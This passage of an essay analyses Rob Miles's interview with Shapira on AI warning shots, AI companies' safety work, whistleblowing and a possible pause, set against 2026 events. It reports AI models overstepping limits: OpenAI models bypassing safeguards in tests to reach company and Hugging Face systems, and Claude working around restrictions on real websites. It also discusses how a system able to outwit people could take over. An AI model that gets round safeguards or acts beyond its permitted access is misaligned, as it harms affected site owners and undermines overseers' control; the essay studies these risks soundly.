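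He said AI systems already do malicious things all the time, but people find it cute. To be frightening, a system would have to think strategically, predict how people will respond and find ways around them, which are also the abilities it would need to take over. He compared people waiting for proof to a police chief in *The Simpsons* who won't act on a death threat until somebody shows him the knife in the victim's back. They want a danger that nobody can deny from a system that can't yet take over, but no such danger will ever appear if convincing people takes at least as much capability as taking over.

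Miles offered this as a possibility and gave a reason to doubt it. He said models are "a lot dirtier" than he would have predicted in 2010, and there are many more of them, so they get many chances to do something catastrophically stupid in public. But he didn't think a stupid disaster would teach the right lesson. He thought the useful warning would come from a system that was almost clever enough to succeed.

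The weak point of his argument is that it treats capability as a single scale. A system might be very good at breaking into computers but bad at holding on to power afterwards, so it could terrify people long before it could beat them. People also differ in how much it takes to frighten them, and security engineers may be alarmed by something that doesn't worry the public.

The events of 2026 test his argument, but they came after the interview, so it doesn't include his view of them. In July, OpenAI's models bypassed safeguards during tests and reached the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026). OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident, which the law firm Paul, Weiss lists among the references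 for its podcast episode *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*.

Then, in September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and now runs frontier training without a live internet connection. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

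These incidents are evidence against the strongest version of Miles's doubt. The systems' behavior alarmed their makers, everybody survived, and a leading company stopped work because of it. The incidents fit his remark about messy models getting many chances to fail where people can see them.

But his bar for a real warning shot was higher. It would have to convince enough of the people who matter, and OpenAI was training again after eleven days. Governments have been slower to react. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. By then both companies were calling for slower development, although AI Forecast Ledger notes that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete measures.

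## What he says about AI companies' safety work and about a pause

Miles is less sure about companies and governments than about AI systems. He told Shapira he was "not an expert in international politics, to put it mildly". He has never worked at an AI company, so he judges the companies by what they publish and what people inside them tell him.

### The race and the people running it

Miles has worried that competition would squeeze out safety work since at least the March 2023 Computerphile video that lethalintelligence mentions. This is probably the episode about Microsoft's new search chatbot, which TheTVDB's *Bing Chat Behaving Badly* (2023) lists as recorded on 3 March and broadcast on 24 March. If so, Miles was worried before GPT-4 came out, and his concern was a company rushing out a faulty product. A company that tests for six more months can lose its customers to one that doesn't,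 so every company may test less than its own managers would like.

By August 2025 his criticism was harsher. He said the people running these companies believe they are more or less building a god, see a double-digit chance that success will drive humanity extinct, "and they are doing it anyway". The description roughly fits Dario Amodei of Anthropic, although the outcome he gives a 25 percent chance needn't mean extinction. It doesn't fit the whole industry, because leaders disagree about the risk and many have given no figure.

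Miles doesn't think most AI company leaders are lying. He worries that a leader's thinking slowly adapts to what wins the company's internal politics, until the leader has lost track of the original plan.

Miles compared AI companies with firms that build aircraft and bridges, which employ people whose job is to say that a design will crash or collapse. He called the lack of such people at AI companies "a damning indictment of the whole industry". Someone, probably Shapira although the transcript credits Miles, then objected that the companies do check each model, but nobody has the job of asking whether the whole enterprise is reckless. Miles granted this, but thought the checks on each model were weak too. He expected management to overrule a safety team that said making a product safe would take a five-year research project.

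OpenAI's halt in September 2026 shows that a company can stop its most important work over a specific fault, but that halt lasted eleven days, far less than five years.

### Anthropic's half-admission

Near the end of the interview, the transcript attributes the line "I'm less impressed with Anthropic now than I was then" to Shapira, but the speaker was probably Miles. "Then" seems to refer to Miles's careers video, which mentioned Anthropic's safety team to viewers looking for jobs, and Shapira's next turn begins with "Right", as if he were answering someone else. The same doubt applies to the next remark, that incentives are slowly pushing Anthropic in OpenAI's direction while many good people there resist. Confirming who said either would require checking the audio.

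Miles wanted Anthropic to tell governments openly that it competes because it thinks it is better equipped than its rivals, but that it would be better if nobody were advancing towards superintelligence. He said the company could do "an enormous amount of good" by saying so.

Anthropic came close to saying this ten months later, in June 2026. *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's research and engineering AI now does, and called an effective slowdown "likely" to be good if it gave people more time. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to join a pause if other developers at or near the frontier also stopped and everyone could verify it. It argued that stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

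In June, Anthropic asked for the means to stop later and promised research on how to verify that others had stopped. Many people described this as a call for a pause, as did Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), but Anthropic didn't ask anyone to stop at that point. It was frank about the competition, but more guarded than Miles wanted about whether the work should be happening at all.

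Jungpil Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, is suspicious of the timing of Anthropic's pause proposal. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days before publishing it, and on the day of publication the Financial Times reported that the company had placed engineers with the US National Security Agency to deploy its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. Neither fact shows that the proposal was insincere. A company can want to slow a race that it is also profiting from, and this is roughly the awkward position Miles wanted Anthropic to admit to. Anthropic's later decision to postpone training its next model is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gives something up by waiting.

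### Whether worried people should work there

Miles and Shapira disagree most about whether people who fear catastrophe should take jobs at these companies. Shapira objects to what he calls "tractability washing". He argues that a company benefits when the public thinks of alignment as a problem one team can work on while everyone else builds the product. If nobody can solve it in the time available, the company should be discussing whether to stop, and a respected safety team helps it avoid that discussion. He thinks Anthropic is arguably the worst offender, because its reputation for caring makes the whole business look acceptable.

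Miles replied that the companies already exist and have safety teams, so those teams should include people who understand the problem. If everybody sensible stays away, he said, the culture gets worse. He thinks these people should go to lunch every day and be pleasant colleagues, but not pretend that things are fine. They should say that the team is nowhere near knowing how to align a superintelligence and that the company should probably stop. He also expects them to be willing to blow the whistle. Shapira thought the time for whistle-blowing had already come, and that most people should be working on governments and the public. Miles called this a false dichotomy, since different people can do each.

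Miles and Shapira disagree less than they seem to. Shapira accepts that sending people to work inside AI companies is better than nothing, and Miles never says that most worried people should work there. Their disagreement is partly technical. Miles thinks alignment short of true superintelligence may be fairly tractable, so he thinks a safety team can do useful work. If Shapira is right that the team will almost certainly fail, its main effect may be to reassure people.

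Two of Miles's arguments are weak. He said that most people can't get a job inside an AI company anyway, "so if you can, why not?" But people Anthropic would hire usually have other good options. Someone Tom Reed interviewed thinks safety talent should move into government, where it is presumably scarcer. Miles also fears that running an AI company changes how its leaders think. But a safety researcher with friends, a salary and shares at the company is under the same pressure, so someone who joined to say "stop" may say it less each year.

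Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic", and called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company. Her view rules out even the employee Miles describes, who joins and openly says that the company should stop. Shapira makes a more careful objection, that even an outspoken employee could make a company look responsible.

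### Leaving and speaking out

Miles was also disappointed with people who left AI companies "clearly under a cloud" and said nothing. He thought they should break their non-disclosure agreements and get sued, because a lawsuit would let lawyers demand internal documents. He offered to cover their legal fees, then suggested a fund to pay them. He has "enormous, enormous respect" for Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who by Shapira's account risked millions of dollars in OpenAI shares to keep their right to speak. OpenAI later let them keep the shares.

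The advice could be ruinous for anyone who followed it without a lawyer. It is also unclear how much the public would learn. Miles said it was "probably true" that there were no dramatic secrets, only people who had talked themselves into a reasonable-sounding plan. He then pointed out that the public doesn't grasp even basic facts already in the open.

His complaint about silence is now out of date. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026, some of them very publicly. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic published a two-page resignation letter warning that "the world is in peril".

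People who stay at AI companies have spoken up too. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, had backed a warning of AI catastrophe that went viral. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". This is good evidence for Miles's side of the argument, because endorsements from people working on the problem at Anthropic helped make the warning credible.

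Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Their dismissal is harder to interpret. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

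OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on handling information. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company didn't link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they were. He had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. In their joint letter, they also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

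OpenAI hasn't published particulars, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Either way, both sides of the dispute over working inside AI companies can cite the episode. Korbak was working inside OpenAI, and METR published a detailed report in late August on an incident that a less open company might have buried. But a security guard then walked him out. According to the letter, such abrupt dismissals make colleagues afraid to speak, and if that is true, the role Miles describes is now harder to fill. Still, Miles asked for people who would be brave and then talk, and all three did so within about a week.

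### What he would stop and what he would allow

Miles finds "Pause AI" an oversimplified slogan, because most AI doesn't worry him, and he joked that his placard would be "mostly footnote". He doesn't want to pause image or song generators, and he wants narrow systems that solve particular problems to keep improving. He does want to stop progress towards superintelligence and on general-purpose agents, especially ones that can help with AI research.

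Shapira said that PauseAI's members mostly want the same thing, a halt to increases in frontier capabilities, with existing products left alone. Miles's version is more permissive toward narrow AI, but it would still hurt the companies' revenue. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Companies sell banks and retailers the same coding agents that speed up their own AI research, so a regulator couldn't easily stop one use and allow the other.

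Shapira then asked whether Miles would push a button that made frontier development illegal everywhere under an international treaty. Miles said he would if the treaty worked, with proper enforcement and a "well-defined" criterion for ending the pause. He was much less hopeful about real politics. He said that whenever anyone attempts a big policy, people twist it, and a small change can make it useless or harmful. For example, a law that capped the size of training runs but exempted military projects would let the race continue in secret.

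He criticises people who dismiss a pause as impossible. He said they may be right, but they should still admit that a pause would be desirable, because believing it can't be achieved makes it harder to achieve. This is partly true of any agreement, since nobody prepares for one they consider hopeless. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was almost impossible. She says the idea has since moved quickly towards the mainstream. She is an activist describing her own cause, but Anthropic's proposal and a US senator's work on a pause bill support her account. Believing a pause is possible doesn't solve the practical problem, which Anthropic points out, that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

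People who call a pause impossible usually cite China. Miles thought that those who said China was racing had never checked its policy or whether it was open to an agreement, and that the claim was politically convenient. He didn't know how true this still was. He also called superintelligence a nuclear weapon "that you can't aim". Hahn disagrees, and thinks AI matters so much to the US-China rivalry that complying with a pause would be strategically irrational for either country.

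Their disagreement depends heavily on how large each government thinks the risk is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values winning the race safely at 100, a joint pause at 60 and catastrophe at minus 200. If it were certain to win and the chance of catastrophe were p, racing would be worth 100 − 300p. This is less than 60 once p exceeds about 13 percent, so even a government certain of winning should then prefer the joint pause. But if it expects its rival to race regardless, stopping alone may leave it with the same danger and no lead. Miles's condition of real enforcement is therefore essential, though a government that puts the risk at 2 percent won't be persuaded even with enforcement.

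His position probably became more explicit between 2023 and 2025 without reversing. He was worried about the race in early 2023, and his 2024 video covered researchers' efforts to slow development until safety work caught up. By August 2025 he was saying what he would stop and on what terms. If the line about Anthropic is his, he had also lost some faith in a company whose safety team he had mentioned to job-seekers. The interview came before Anthropic's proposal and OpenAI's dismissals, so we can't tell from it whether those events changed his mind.

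### The case against pausing

Nick Bostrom, one of Miles's early influences, objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for people alive today, building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them. Everyone now alive will die of something, and a superintelligence that went well might prevent most of those deaths.

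Rough arithmetic shows how much a pause would have to lower the risk to be worth it for people alive today. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end such deaths, building it now would give each person a 70 percent chance of benefiting. After a one-year pause, 99.25 percent of people would still be alive to benefit, so the pause would be worth it if it lowered the risk by just over half a percentage point. A ten-year pause would need to lower it by about five and a half points.

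These targets are hard to meet if nothing gets done during the pause, but fairly easy if the pause makes alignment much more reliable. Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it fully. The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, he calculated that if future generations count equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of more than ten million years. Miles's exemption for narrow AI would also make waiting less harmful, because medical systems could keep improving.

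Another objection is that a pause would weaken the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Safety researchers learn by studying new systems, and some critics doubt that they would achieve much without them. Miles insists on technical work during a pause ("what if you pause, what next?"), so he needs an answer, and an experiment that Anthropic describes provides part of one. The company gave Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring. Still, a pause at today's level would leave researchers with very capable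 assistants.

A badly designed pause could also make the restart more dangerous. If a treaty banned large training runs but let companies keep buying chips and improving their methods, AI could advance suddenly when the ban ended. Careful developers might stop while reckless ones carried on. Miles's wording, "progress toward super intelligence", would cover better methods as well as bigger computers, but inspectors would find methods much harder to monitor than data centres.

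Another fear is that a pause would never end. Officials get blamed for disasters they allow but rarely for cures that arrive late, so they would always have a reason to wait another year. Hahn complains that Anthropic's proposal sets no conditions for resuming, which makes a pause "merely a deferral". Miles asks for such conditions but doesn't supply any. Shapira suggested resuming when technical work shows that a good outcome is very likely, which resembles the argument Miles expects from skyscraper engineers. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as good enough, and the companies with the most expertise would also have the most money at stake.

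### Slogans and protests

Miles prefers explanations to slogans. He told Shapira that a slogan people can chant almost has to be "not quite true". But he is comfortable with the simple message that the risk from very advanced AGI is unacceptably high and society is handling it terribly. He also liked the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it makes clear that nobody should expect to win the race.

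Miles's calm manner is partly temperament and partly tactics. He said a less even-keeled man in his position would be "running in circles and screaming and shouting". He said somebody should be doing that, but many of his viewers would stop listening if he did. He accused many people in the field of "tremendous cowardice" for hiding what they think so that others will take them seriously. But he doubted that more alarm would always help, because involving more people makes coordination harder, and some people hear only that AI could be enormously powerful, get excited and try to build it faster.

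PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2025* lists Miles as a speaker at a volunteer training event that ended in a protest. He was puzzled that so few committed activists had taken up the issue, and predicted that a mass movement against AI would mostly be about lost jobs, with extinction a small part of it.

In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The organisers wanted chief executives to support a pause publicly, so extinction was more central than Miles had predicted. But 300 people is not a mass movement, and there are signs that other worries would draw a bigger one. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* cites Social Change Lab research which found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.
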